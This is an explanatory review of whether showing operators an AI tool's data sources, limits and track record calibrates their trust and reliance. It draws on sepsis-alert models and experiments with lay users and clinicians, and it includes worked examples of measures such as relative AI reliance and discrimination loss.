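# Showing AI data sources, limits and track record to operators: does it calibrate trust?

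## The three features and the problem they address

AI decision-support tools advise operators, the people who make or carry out a decision, such as a doctor reading a scan or a pilot choosing where to divert. Some of the advice is wrong, and operators rarely have time to check all of it. Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the system is, overall and from case to case. Designers have tried to produce it with three kinds of display. Provenance indicators show the data behind an output, limitation statements describe where the system is weak or outside its training conditions, and performance feedback shows how often the system has been right.

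### A sepsis alert

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, responds best to early treatment, so many hospitals run software that looks for it in patients' records. One widely used product is the Epic Sepsis Model, from the health-record company Epic Systems. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 731 hospitals were using its second version as of August 2025. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and an alert appears when the score passes a threshold the hospital has chosen.

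In its barest form, that alert gives a name, a score of 30 and a prompt to consider sepsis. The operator has to decide whether to order tests and antibiotics or move on to the next patient, and the score is not much help. A higher score means higher risk, but the number is not a probability, as Tuttle, Maas and colleagues noted in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026). The same score can also mean different things at different hospitals. Wong's team calculated the threshold at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases in four US health systems. It was 14 at the University of Michigan, 29 at Oregon Health & Science University, 35 at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 37 at Emory in Atlanta, so a score of 30 would exceed the threshold at only the first two.

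A provenance indicator would show the laboratory results and vital signs behind the score, with the time of each. It could also identify the training data, which matters because hospitals can retune the model on their own past patients. All four hospital systems in the Wong study had retuned it, whereas Tuttle and colleagues tested the untuned version at three hospitals around Boston.

A limitation statement could cover the first hour of care and the type of hospital. Epic recommends disregarding scores from the first hour unless a complete blood count is back, because they vary too much. Depending on the site, between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and without a blood count. The model also did worse at the two sites made up only of tertiary centers, the large referral hospitals that take complicated patients.

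Performance feedback would show the operator how often the model's alerts are correct, which the score does not. At the 60% threshold, between 13% and 26% of the hospital stays the model flagged involved sepsis, so most alerts were false.

### Trust, reliance and automation bias

The vocabulary for this problem comes from research on older forms of automation, such as autopilots and factory controllers. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished the proper use of automation from misuse, which is relying on it too much; disuse, which is neglecting it; and abuse, which is when designers and managers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator. Misuse corresponds to what researchers on AI advice now call over-reliance, which is following wrong advice, and disuse corresponds to under-reliance, which is rejecting correct advice.

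Parasuraman and Riley traced much disuse to false alarms, and many false alarms to designers who set the alarm threshold without considering how rare the condition was. The sepsis model shows how strongly rarity affects the share of alerts that are false. In Tuttle and colleagues' data, about 33 of every 1,000 hospital stays involved sepsis. At a threshold of 25, the model flagged 62% of those, or about 20. It also flagged 12.4% of the other 967, or about 120. So only about one in seven flagged patients had sepsis, even though the model correctly classified about seven-eighths of the patients without it. An operator who learns to dismiss these alerts will usually be right, but will also dismiss some alerts for patients who need antibiotics.

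In *Trust in automation* (2004), a review that drew on psychology and organizational research, Lee and See defined trust as an attitude: the expectation that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is a behavior that also depends on workload, self-confidence and the effort of using the system. A nurse may trust an alert but not act on it because another patient needs emergency care, or distrust it but act anyway because the hospital's protocol requires it.

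This matters for reading the evidence because a questionnaire about trust is much cheaper to run than a test of decisions. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, reviewed six empirical studies and found that most measured self-reported trust or willingness to adopt a system. Only one deliberately exposed people to AI errors, and in that experiment reliance fell less than trust ratings did. Six papers are a small sample and one experiment is weak evidence for a general law, but the result is reason enough not to treat a change in reported trust as proof of a change in decisions.

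Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of searching for information oneself. It produces two kinds of error. In a commission error, the operator acts on wrong advice, such as by starting antibiotics after a false alert without checking the patient's other results. In an omission error, the operator misses a problem because the system did not flag it. Both are forms of over-reliance, since an operator who assumes that no alert means no problem is also relying on the system. Omission errors are harder to design for because there may be nothing on the screen to attach a warning to. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the other 40% produce no alert in time.

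In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments on automation bias and on complacency, the related failure to monitor a system when other tasks compete for attention. They found complacency in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not overcome it. This is one reason to change the display instead of waiting for operators to learn from experience.

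Lee and See's main legacy is the goal they set for the change. Their first piece of design advice was to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust". The distinction matters because displays can raise trust for reasons unconnected with how well a system works. Their review cites research in which web users found a site more credible if it listed a physical address, and another study in which more realistic imagery led people to rely more on a target-detection aid. A provenance panel or an accuracy figure could have the same effect simply by looking professional. If operators then follow both good and bad advice more often, the feature has only made the system more persuasive.

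Lee and See also saw that trust should rise and fall with the system's capability as the situation changes, so a correct average is not enough. Someone who knows that one alert in seven is right has an accurate view of the sepsis model overall, but may be unable to tell which alert is right. Discrimination means telling right advice from wrong case by case, and researchers measure it separately from the overall match between trust and reliability. Lee and See advised designers to show past performance and how it varies with the situation, along with the system's purpose and intended range of use. This advice outlines both performance feedback and limitation statements, but they offered it as tentative guidance from a theoretical model and had not tested it as a package.

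### Variants of each feature

Each of the three names covers several quite different displays, and it would be surprising if they all worked equally well.

Provenance can mean the training data. Sepsis Watch, the Duke University Hospital system in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, drew on 42,000 inpatient encounters and 32 million data points. A display of that fact would be the same for every patient, so it could help with a particular case only if the operator knew enough about the patients in the data to judge whether this one resembled them. Provenance can also mean the inputs for the case at hand and their age. TREWS, the sepsis system in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, has a page that lists the measurements the model used for the patient, with their values. An operator who sees an implausible blood pressure there has a reason to doubt that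 patient's score. The age of the inputs needs its own display, because a score recalculated a minute ago may still depend on a blood test from the previous evening. In tools that answer questions in prose, provenance usually means cited sources, which the operator can open and compare with the answer.

Limitation statements range from general to specific. A general disclaimer that the system can make mistakes is true of every output, so it cannot help anyone decide which outputs to trust. A description of the system's weak areas is more useful. It may appear in a model card (a short document that gives a model's intended use, data, test results and limits) or on a similar label. The sepsis model COMPOSER, from the University of California San Diego, has such a limit. Its developers trained it on emergency and intensive-care patients and did not optimize it for ordinary wards. The operator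 still has to remember the description and recognize when a case fits it.

Software can check each case and warn the operator when it is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the data the model learned from, because the model's tested accuracy may not hold there. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, built this check into COMPOSER, which predicts sepsis. The software first compares the patient's data with two stored collections of examples, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without. It calculates a risk only if the data conform closely enough, and otherwise outputs "indeterminate". It labelled roughly 20% of the hourly readings from patients without sepsis as indeterminate, and 8% of those from patients with it.

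The "indeterminate" label also addresses one source of omission errors. A patient can get a low score simply because many measurements are missing, and a low score looks reassuring, whereas "indeterminate" does not. But Shashikumar and colleagues conceded that it was not obvious how the operator should respond differently to the label than to a low score. They suggested splitting the label by cause, so that a label for missing data might prompt an order for more laboratory tests.

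The simplest form of performance feedback is a stated figure, but that figure can depend on how false alerts are counted. Tuttle and colleagues evaluated the Epic model in two ways on the same hospital stays. Counting by patient, they took the highest score before sepsis began, or the highest of the whole stay for patients who never developed it, and found six false alerts for every true one. They then went through each stay hour by hour, checking whether sepsis followed a high score within eight hours, and found 24 false alerts for every true one. A hospital could truthfully display either ratio, and operators would presumably treat the alerts differently depending on which one they saw.

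A running record replaces the fixed figure with a tally of recent results, preferably local ones. The data for it often exist already. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) report in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* that the team behind COMPOSER at UC San Diego runs biweekly checks of the model's sensitivity and the share of its alerts that are correct, to catch deterioration and trigger retraining. They describe the nurse's alert as containing a warning of risk and the model's top reasons.

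In the remaining variant, the operator learns after each case whether the flagged patient had sepsis. The accuracy operators see for themselves (observed accuracy) can differ from the accuracy they are told about (stated accuracy), particularly after a run of good or bad luck. The advice can also affect the recorded outcome. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as septic only if clinicians had ordered cultures and given antibiotics, and they acknowledged that alerts may influence those orders. An alert that prompts treatment can therefore increase its own chance of being counted as correct.

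### Confidence scores and explanations

Two other displays often appear alongside these features, and the studies use them as comparisons. One is a confidence score, the model's own estimate of how likely an output is to be correct. Performance feedback comes from checking past outputs against what happened, so a model can be highly confident and have a poor record. A confidence score also differs from a limitation statement, because a model may give a confident answer about a patient unlike any in its training data, which is when an operator would want a warning. The version of COMPOSER in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* handles unfamiliar cases and uncertain ones separately. It rejects unfamiliar cases. When a familiar case gets a score in a range where the model's predictions are known to be uncertain, a language model works through alternative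 diagnoses.

Explanations show which factors drove an output or how the model reached it. They are easy to mistake for provenance because the two tend to appear together. On the TREWS page, the list of measurements is provenance, and it lets an operator catch a wrong or outdated input. The stars beside the most important measurements are explanation. The software assigns them by replacing each value with the population average and calculating how much the predicted risk changes. The stars show which measurements influenced the prediction, but not whether the prediction is right.

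### What each kind of evidence can show

Experiments with lay participants give the cleanest comparisons. Researchers can randomly assign people to different displays, and because they know which advice is wrong, they can count how often each group follows it. However, the participants are usually doing an unfamiliar task for a small payment, and their decisions don't affect a real patient. Studies with trained operators test people with real expertise but have fewer participants, and most still use simulated cases in which errors may be far more common than at work.

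Interviews and usability tests show what operators want and whether they understand a prototype, but they cannot establish that it improves decisions. In *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition*, many hospital clinicians thought they could act on a plain statement such as an 80% chance of septic shock within 24 hours. They wanted a probability, but this doesn't establish whether they would notice when the 80% was wrong.

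Studies of deployed systems involve real stakes, but too many things change at once. After COMPOSER went live in two emergency departments, 9.5% of sepsis patients died in hospital, compared with the 11.4% that a statistical model projected without it. Boussina and colleagues cautioned that a before-and-after study without randomization cannot establish whether the software caused the difference. Such a study is even less able to isolate the effect of one element of the display, because the hospitals introduced the model, the alert and the staff training together.

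Accident reports are the most direct evidence of the harm these features are meant to prevent. Investigators can often reconstruct what was on the screen and what the operator did next, but it is harder to establish whether a missing warning would have changed the decision. The reports also cover only cases that ended badly, so they can't be used to count the operators who saw the same screen and caught the error.

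## What the features could achieve in theory, and how calibration is measured

An operator with AI advice must choose between the system's judgment and their own, either of which can be wrong. If all mistakes are equally harmful, the operator should follow the AI when it is more likely than they are to be right about the case at hand. The right choice therefore depends on the operator's accuracy as well as the system's. For example, an operator who is right half the time should follow a system that is right 60% of the time, but an operator who is right 70% of the time should ignore it.

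When some mistakes do more harm than others, the operator has to compare the expected harm of each choice instead. If one flagged patient in seven has sepsis, acting on every alert means six needless work-ups for each useful one. That is still the better policy if missing a case does more than six times the harm of a needless work-up. The examples in this section treat all mistakes as equally harmful to keep the arithmetic simple.

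A display can help an operator apply the rule in two ways. It can correct their level of trust, meaning how often they expect the AI to be right overall, or it can help them tell right advice from wrong.

### Why an overall figure cannot improve discrimination

Suppose an operator believes that the AI is right 60% of the time and then learns that the true figure is 80%. Their overall odds that the AI is right rise from 1.5:1 to 4:1. They may also have noticed something about the case, such as an odd laboratory value, that makes them doubt the advice. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the AI is right on this case are the overall odds multiplied by a factor for that evidence. The new figure changes only the overall odds, so it multiplies the odds for every case by the same amount, about 2.7. The operator will now follow more advice, but the ranking of cases from most to least doubtful stays the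 same, because only information that varies from case to case can change it.

Correcting an operator's estimate of the AI's accuracy can still improve their decisions a lot. An operator who is right 70% of the time and thinks the AI is right 60% of the time will ignore its advice. If they learn that the AI is right 80% of the time and start following its advice, their accuracy rises by ten percentage points. Learning this does not change the accuracy of an operator who already follows all of the AI's advice.

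How much more there is to gain depends on the kind of errors the AI makes. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, distinguish random errors, which have no pattern a person could detect, from systematic ones. If all the errors are random, the best policy is to follow either the operator or the AI every time, whichever is better on average. Only systematic errors give the operator a reason to judge each case separately, so provenance indicators and limitation statements would have to reveal those errors.

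### A worked example

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, 800 resemble the AI's training data and 200 do not. The AI is right on 90% of the 800 and 40% of the 200, which is 720 plus 80 cases, or 80% overall. The operator working alone is right on 70% of each kind.

Always following the AI gives 80% accuracy. If a flag perfectly identifies unfamiliar cases and the operator uses their own judgment whenever it appears, accuracy rises to 86%. The AI still gets 720 of the familiar cases right, and the operator gets 140 of the unfamiliar ones right.

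Real flags make mistakes. Suppose one catches 70% of the unfamiliar cases and wrongly marks 10% of the familiar ones. It then appears on 140 unfamiliar and 80 familiar cases, and the operator gets 154 of those 220 right. The AI handles the rest and gets 648 of 720 familiar cases and 24 of 60 unfamiliar ones right. Together they get 826 cases right, or 82.6%, so the imperfect flag gives less than half the gain of the perfect one.

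This result assumes that the AI's accuracy within each kind of case does not depend on the flag, so the AI would have been right on 90% of the 80 familiar cases that were wrongly marked. A flag would do better if it tended to mark the familiar cases the AI gets wrong.

False flags do a lot of harm because familiar cases are so common. Each unfamiliar case that the operator takes over adds 0.3 correct decisions on average, and each familiar one subtracts 0.2. If the flag catches 70% of unfamiliar cases and operators obey it, it does more harm than good once it also marks more than about 26% of familiar cases.

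The operator's ability matters just as much, because a patient who is unusual for the model may be unusual for the doctor too. If the operator were right on only 45% of unfamiliar cases, even a perfect flag would raise accuracy from 80% to 81%.

A timestamp on an old blood test could serve as the flag instead of a formal out-of-distribution warning, if scores based on old inputs are wrong more often.

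### How slowly a track record informs

Performance feedback gives only a rough estimate of the AI's accuracy when it is based on few cases. Suppose an operator has watched the AI give 20 pieces of advice, 16 of them right. The observed accuracy is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%, so an operator who is right 70% of the time still cannot tell whether the AI is better than they are. If the AI stays at 80%, it takes about 100 cases to narrow the interval to 71% to 87%, which excludes the operator's 70%.

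A record that separates familiar from unfamiliar cases could improve discrimination as well as the level of trust, but it needs more data. If about one case in five is unfamiliar, the first 20 cases would include only about four. After 100 cases there would be about 20, and if the AI had been right on eight of them, the interval for its accuracy on unfamiliar cases would be 22% to 61%. That is low enough for the operator to decide to use their own judgment on such cases. This kind of record also requires someone to have already sorted the cases into the right kinds.

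A software update can make the record obsolete, because the past results came from a different model. Overall accuracy may improve while the weak area gets worse. If an update took the AI to 95% on familiar cases and 25% on unfamiliar ones, overall accuracy would rise to 81%. An operator who saw only that number would have no reason to be more careful with unfamiliar cases.

A shift in the case mix can do similar damage even if the software stays the same. If half the cases were unfamiliar instead of a fifth, the AI would be right only 65% of the time, and an operator still relying on the old 80% figure would do worse than one who ignored the AI. The perfect flag would give 80% accuracy and the imperfect one 74.5%, because both depend on the individual case. A running record would eventually reflect the change. Limiting the record to the last 20 cases would make it reflect the change sooner,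 but the interval would be wide again.

*Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) surveys 96 studies that tried to match users' trust to what a system could do. In one of them, users reacted rather slowly to changes in reliability. Those who saw it fall from 100% to 80% thought the system was less reliable than did users who had seen a steady 80%. When reliability rose, users were slow to notice the improvement.

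### Trust ratings

Wischnewski and colleagues' main criticism in the survey is of how researchers measured calibration. Most often, researchers compared the average trust ratings of people using a more reliable system with those of people using a less reliable one, and counted trust as calibrated if the first group's ratings were higher. The survey's objection is that this is only a relative measure. People might rate a good system 6 out of 7 and a poor one 5, which is the right order, and still trust the poor one far too much.

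Some studies correlated trust with reliability, which shows whether the two rise and fall together but not whether trust changes by the right amount. Another 18 papers compared behavior with an ideal. In one, participants looking for dangerous vehicles could check images themselves or delegate them to an automated aid, and the researchers calculated the best number to delegate. This method comes much closer to measuring reliance, although a participant may delegate too much just to save effort.

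Ratings are somewhat related to behavior. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who reported more reliance on the AI also agreed with its advice more often, but the correlation was 0.425, which leaves about 82% of the variation in agreement unexplained. Because the measure covers agreement with advice in general, it doesn't show whether these participants were better at recognizing correct advice.

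A more direct measure subtracts the system's real accuracy from the user's trust rating. A rating of 90 for a system that is right 70% of the time gives an over-trust gap of 20 points. This makes sense only if a trust rating of 90 means something like 90% accuracy. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) used this kind of measure in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* and found that lay users barely separated trust from estimated accuracy, which makes the comparison less arbitrary. But a gap calculated from averages still doesn't measure discrimination. In the worked example, a user who rated every case 80 would have an average gap of zero without knowing which advice was wrong.

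Calibration can also describe a model's confidence scores, and the same problem arises there. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. The AI in the worked example could display 80% on every case and have an expected calibration error of zero. Showing 90% on familiar cases and 40% on unfamiliar ones would be equally well calibrated and far more useful.

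Even a well-calibrated score may not change what people do. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, showed rain forecasts to 150 online workers, who rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. Another 175 played loan officers. Calibration cut the rain model's error from 8.9 points to 0.8, yet participants' decisions followed the forecasts about as closely as before. Their decisions followed the forecasts more closely when the researchers distorted the calibrated figures to offset people's tendency to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones.

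Trust ratings did not differ significantly between these versions, so a questionnaire alone would not have detected the change in behavior. It is less clear whether the change was an improvement, because Nizri and colleagues measured how closely decisions tracked the predictions, and a person can also closely track wrong predictions.

### Agreement and relative reliance

The simplest measure of reliance is how often people end up agreeing with the AI. A better one splits agreement by whether the advice was right, which separates over-reliance from under-reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that used objective measures and found that 13 reported over-reliance but only eight reported under-reliance. A study that reports only over-reliance can make a display look successful when it has just made people less likely to follow the AI's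 advice, whether right or wrong.

Schemmer and colleagues argue that even the split version can mislead. A doctor who agrees with a correct diagnosis may have judged the advice well, or may have reached the same diagnosis without it. To separate the two, they ask people to decide first, then see the advice, then decide again. They count only the cases in which the first answer and the advice differ. Two measures follow:

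- Relative AI reliance takes the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, and gives the share in which they switched to the AI's answer.
- Relative self-reliance takes the cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, and gives the share in which they kept their own answer.

Someone who could always tell whether the AI was right would score 100% on both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Someone who switches to the AI's answer regardless of whether it is right will have scores that add up to 100%. For example, if they switch in 30% of disagreements, their relative AI reliance is 30% and their relative self-reliance is 70%.

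These measures show how a display can raise trust and agreement without improving discrimination. If the decisions in the earlier example of 1,000 cases are yes-or-no, and the operator's errors are unrelated to the AI's within each kind of case, then both are right on 560 cases and both are wrong on 60. The AI alone is right on 240 and the operator alone on 140, so they disagree on 380.

At first the operator switches to the AI's answer in a quarter of the disagreements, chosen at random. Then the vendor adds a polished panel describing the training data. The operator's trust rating goes up, and they now switch in three-quarters of the disagreements, still at random. The last column of the table shows what would happen if they instead had a perfect flag and followed the AI on familiar cases and their own judgment on unfamiliar ones.

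| | Before | With the panel | With a perfect flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| All advice followed | 71.5% | 90.5% | 89.2% |
| Right advice followed | 77.5% | 92.5% | 97% |
| Wrong advice followed | 47.5% | 82.5% | 58% |
| Relative AI reliance | 25% | 75% | 90% |
| Relative self-reliance | 75% | 25% | 60% |
| Final decisions right, all cases | 72.5% | 77.5% | 86% |
| Final decisions right, unfamiliar cases | 62.5% | 47.5% | 70% |

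Overall agreement is almost the same with the panel as with the flag, but the relative measures differ. With the panel they still add up to 100%, because the operator has no better idea than before which advice is right. With the flag they add up to 150%.

Overall accuracy can also mislead. The panel raises it by five points, because the AI is usually right when it and the operator disagree. But accuracy falls by 15 points on unfamiliar cases, where the operator most needed help.

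Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) point out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that a display can raise accuracy just by getting people to follow more advice. Suppose an AI advising on yes-or-no decisions is right 80% of the time, and a display makes people ten percentage points more likely to follow its advice, whether right or wrong. They gain eight points of accuracy from the right advice and lose two from the wrong advice, for a net gain of six. Schoeffer and colleagues therefore recommend studying reliance and decision quality together, since neither is a substitute for the other.

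*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar pattern in real data. Adding written explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, which is not a significant difference. The effect of explanations on how often people followed the AI did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice, so the higher score is not evidence that people got better at telling right advice from wrong.

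The two-step method discards every case in which the operator and the AI agree at the outset, 620 of the 1,000 in the example. Those include the 60 cases in which both are wrong, which matter because a doctor may well stop looking once the AI confirms a mistaken diagnosis. As Schoeffer and colleagues also point out, many real decisions do not include an independent human judgment before the advice arrives, and people may stick to a first answer because they have already committed to it. Experiments use the method anyway because researchers need a first answer to know what the advice changed. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a version of it and 20 had novices as participants, so most findings from these measures so far concern people with little expertise in the task.

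### Measuring reliance by its results

Counting right and wrong choices treats every error alike. Following the AI when it has a 49% chance of being right counts the same as following it at 5%, if the advice proves wrong both times. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, compare people's results with those of an ideal decision-maker instead. They define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which a person goes with the AI, and then calculate four scores:

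- The baseline, R₀, is the better of always following the AI and always following the human.
- The benchmark, R, is the score of an ideal decision-maker who uses all the available information about each case.
- The constrained benchmark, Rₘ, is the best score possible for someone with the same reliance level as the actual person.
- The behavioral score, B, is what the person achieved.

The difference between R and Rₘ is reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The difference between Rₘ and B is discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both by R − R₀, the most that combining human and AI could add.

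In the worked example, the score is accuracy and the ideal decision-maker sees only whether a case is familiar. R₀ is 80% and R is 86%, with the ideal decision-maker following the AI in about 72% of disagreements. Before the panel, the operator is 13.5 points short of the benchmark, of which 10.4 are reliance loss and 3.1 are discrimination loss. With the panel, the shortfall is 8.5 points, of which 0.7 is reliance loss and 7.8 is discrimination loss. The operator now follows the AI about as often as they should, so another display aimed at the overall level of trust would have almost nothing left to correct.

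Guo and colleagues found this pattern when they reanalyzed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues that used questions from the US law school entrance test. Participants with AI advice had done better than either the AI or people alone, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had not helped further because people relied on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that participants followed the AI too often, but found that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

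The size of that loss depends on how much the ideal decision-maker knows. Where every case is different, Guo and colleagues estimated an upper bound by treating the data as if the right choice were always knowable. In the worked example, this would raise the benchmark from 86% to 94%, and the loss would include the operator's failure to spot errors nobody could have predicted. They also calculated a more cautious lower bound by grouping similar cases, and reached the same conclusions.

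One result from Guo and colleagues seems to contradict the argument that an overall accuracy figure cannot improve discrimination. In an experiment by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Those who saw the model's overall accuracy beside its advice had less discrimination loss than those who saw a heatmap explanation. Guo and colleagues concluded that the accuracy figure had helped people recognize when the AI's judgment was better than their own.

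The way discrimination loss is defined may explain part of the difference. A person who always follows the AI has no discrimination loss by definition, because accepting all the advice leaves no choice about which advice to accept. The group that saw the accuracy figure accepted the AI's advice more often than any other group, and the AI was so much better at the task than the participants that always following it was close to ideal. The figure may also have made people more consistent, but the result is weak evidence that they could tell right advice from wrong.

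In the third experiment they reanalyzed, by Fogliato and colleagues, participants estimated whether defendants would be re-arrested, and some had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's. Those who answered first had lower reliance loss and slightly higher discrimination loss than those who saw the advice immediately. So asking for a first answer, which is necessary to measure both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, can change how people use the advice.

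## Experiments on showing where the AI's information comes from

A provenance indicator can change a decision in two ways. People may use it to check the advice, for example by opening a cited page and finding that it contradicts the answer. Or they may find the advice more believable just because it comes with sources, without looking at them closely.

If people use the sources to check the AI's advice, they should follow right advice more often and wrong advice less often, and those who open the sources should benefit most. If the sources merely reassure people, people should follow both right and wrong advice more often without opening any sources, and irrelevant sources should have about the same effect as relevant ones.

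### Descriptions of the training data

Anik and Bunt (2021), in *Data-Centric Explanations*, designed a display of training data for ordinary users. They rewrote datasheets, a standard form of documentation that dataset creators write for developers, as questions and answers. Its five parts covered how the data were collected, the demographics of the people in them, recommended uses, potential issues such as known errors, and general information. For a set of face photographs, the collection part gave the number of images and explained that a person had labelled each expression by looking at the face and its context. Anik and Bunt interviewed 17 people about an early version, then dropped the questions about who had created, funded and maintained the dataset because people understood that information but did not find it useful.

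They then recruited 27 people, from beginners to people with machine-learning training, and showed them the display for four fictional systems. Two of the systems, one that recommended bail decisions and one that recognized facial expressions, had obviously flawed data, with small samples, unbalanced demographics and a history of problems. The data for the other two, one that assessed university applications and one that identified speakers by voice, looked fairly balanced. The median trust score, on a scale from 6 to 42, was 31 for the systems with balanced data and 26.5 for those with flawed data.

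Trust therefore moved in the right direction, but not very far. The midpoint of the scale is 24, so the typical participant still leaned towards trusting systems whose documentation listed serious problems. The data may not have caused the difference, because the flaws always appeared with the same two systems, and people may distrust software that recommends bail decisions regardless of its training data. Everyone saw a display for every system, so there was no comparison with showing nothing. Participants also made no decisions using the systems' advice, so the experiment did not measure reliance, only trust.

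In the interviews, 22 of the 27 participants said the contents of the display had affected their trust. The other five said its mere presence had raised their trust, because they saw it as an effort to be transparent. But the conditions favored careful reading. Anik and Bunt asked participants to go through each display, because pilot testers had needed direction on what to do once they opened it. Participants spent about 31 minutes on the four displays and their questionnaires, or nearly eight minutes per system, which is more time than most operators have.

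Such a display can improve discrimination only if the operator compares the case at hand with the data. At least one participant reasoned this way, saying that if only 1% of the people in an admissions dataset were Indian, an Indian applicant would have reason to doubt the system's decision. Eighteen participants named the demographic information as the most influential part of the display, which is encouraging because that part best supports such comparisons. However, someone who makes this point in an interview may still not notice the mismatch during a real decision.

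The follow-up work pays more attention to side effects. Anik and Bunt (2023) warned in *Understanding and Mitigating the Negative Consequences of Training Dataset Explanations* that these displays, like other explanations of AI, can do harm as well as good. A 2024 study listed on the University of Manitoba's *Data-Centric Explanations* project page examined how the displays help users criticize AI systems and whether the style of presentation matters.

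Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, measured decisions instead of attitudes. Their 330 online participants each made 30 judgments about whether a skin lesion was malignant, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was genuine. They could make each judgment themselves or hand it to one of ten AI systems, and they learned afterwards whether the answer was right. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%.

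In the hardest version, nine of the ten systems were bad, but three of those still had a high accuracy score. These three represented products that do well in tests but fail in use because of problems with their training data. Fifty people saw no information about the systems, another 50 saw the accuracy scores, and another 30 saw the scores and a label rating each system's data quality as high or low. Only the good system had a high rating, so the label was enough to identify it.

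The accuracy scores alone did not significantly improve results in this version, because three of the four systems with high scores were bad. People who also saw the data-quality label got about three more answers right out of every ten than people who saw nothing. They avoided the bad systems but delegated only 57.7% of their decisions. If they had delegated all 30 to the good system, they could have expected to get 27 right, about five more than they did. These figures imply that they were right on only about half of the decisions they kept. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control or lingering distrust as reasons, but they could not separate these explanations in this experiment.

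This is the best behavioral evidence here that information about training data can help people, but the case was unusually easy. Participants saw a truthful verdict on the label, so they did not have to work out whether a dataset suited their task. Readers of real documentation, including the model-card items that US rules required of certified health-record software, have to make that judgment themselves. The label also helped people choose a system before they saw any advice. A nurse with only one sepsis model has no such choice, and a "high quality" label would not help the nurse identify the model's wrong alerts.

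### Cited sources in written answers

Unlike a description of the training data, citations come with a particular answer and may contradict it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, could test whether people used citations to spot wrong answers, because they knew which answers were wrong and recorded who opened the links.

They gave 308 US adults eight factual questions each, with answers from a fictional chatbot called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong, though participants did not know this and got no feedback. Right and wrong answers appeared in four forms: alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three links, or with both. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search the web themselves. The questions were ones that fewer than half of the people in a pilot test had answered correctly, such as whether more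 than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. (They do not.)

The table shows how often participants' final answers agreed with Theta's. The last column averages their accuracy over right and wrong answers.

| What participants saw | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
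| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Shown only the answer, people agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right, probably because people tend to get these questions wrong anyway. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources were more useful because they raised agreement by six points when Theta was right and lowered it by ten when it was wrong, as expected if people checked them. The six-point rise was not statistically significant on its own, but the difference between the two effects was.

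The improvement was modest: people who saw sources still accepted more than two-thirds of the wrong answers. When the sources came with an explanation, people accepted 76.9% of the wrong answers, almost as many as with no sources. That combination is also the closest to what chatbots normally produce.

The explanation could still be worth including with a more accurate chatbot. If people behaved the same way, showing the explanation and sources together would lead to more right final answers than showing sources alone once the chatbot was right more than about 57% of the time. But the gain would come from people agreeing with the chatbot more often, as with the polished panel in the previous section's example, without getting any better at spotting its mistakes.

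#### Who opened the links

Most participants, 189 of the 308, never opened a link, while 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance. Overall, participants opened links for about 26% of the answers that had them. They spent about 2.1 minutes on a question when they opened a link, compared with 1.1 minutes when they didn't.

When Theta was wrong, participants got the question right 37.0% of the time if they opened a link, 24.2% if they left the links unopened, and 19.5% if the answer had no links. They opened links for only a quarter of the wrong answers, so those cases account for a little over half of the total improvement over answers without links. This split is rough because participants chose whether to click, and the more careful ones might have done better anyway.

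The remaining improvement came from people who did not open the links. They accepted slightly fewer wrong answers than people who saw no links, although they should have accepted more if the unopened links had only reassured them. The difference is under five points and may be due to chance. Some of them may also have already known the answer, or learned something from the visible web addresses.

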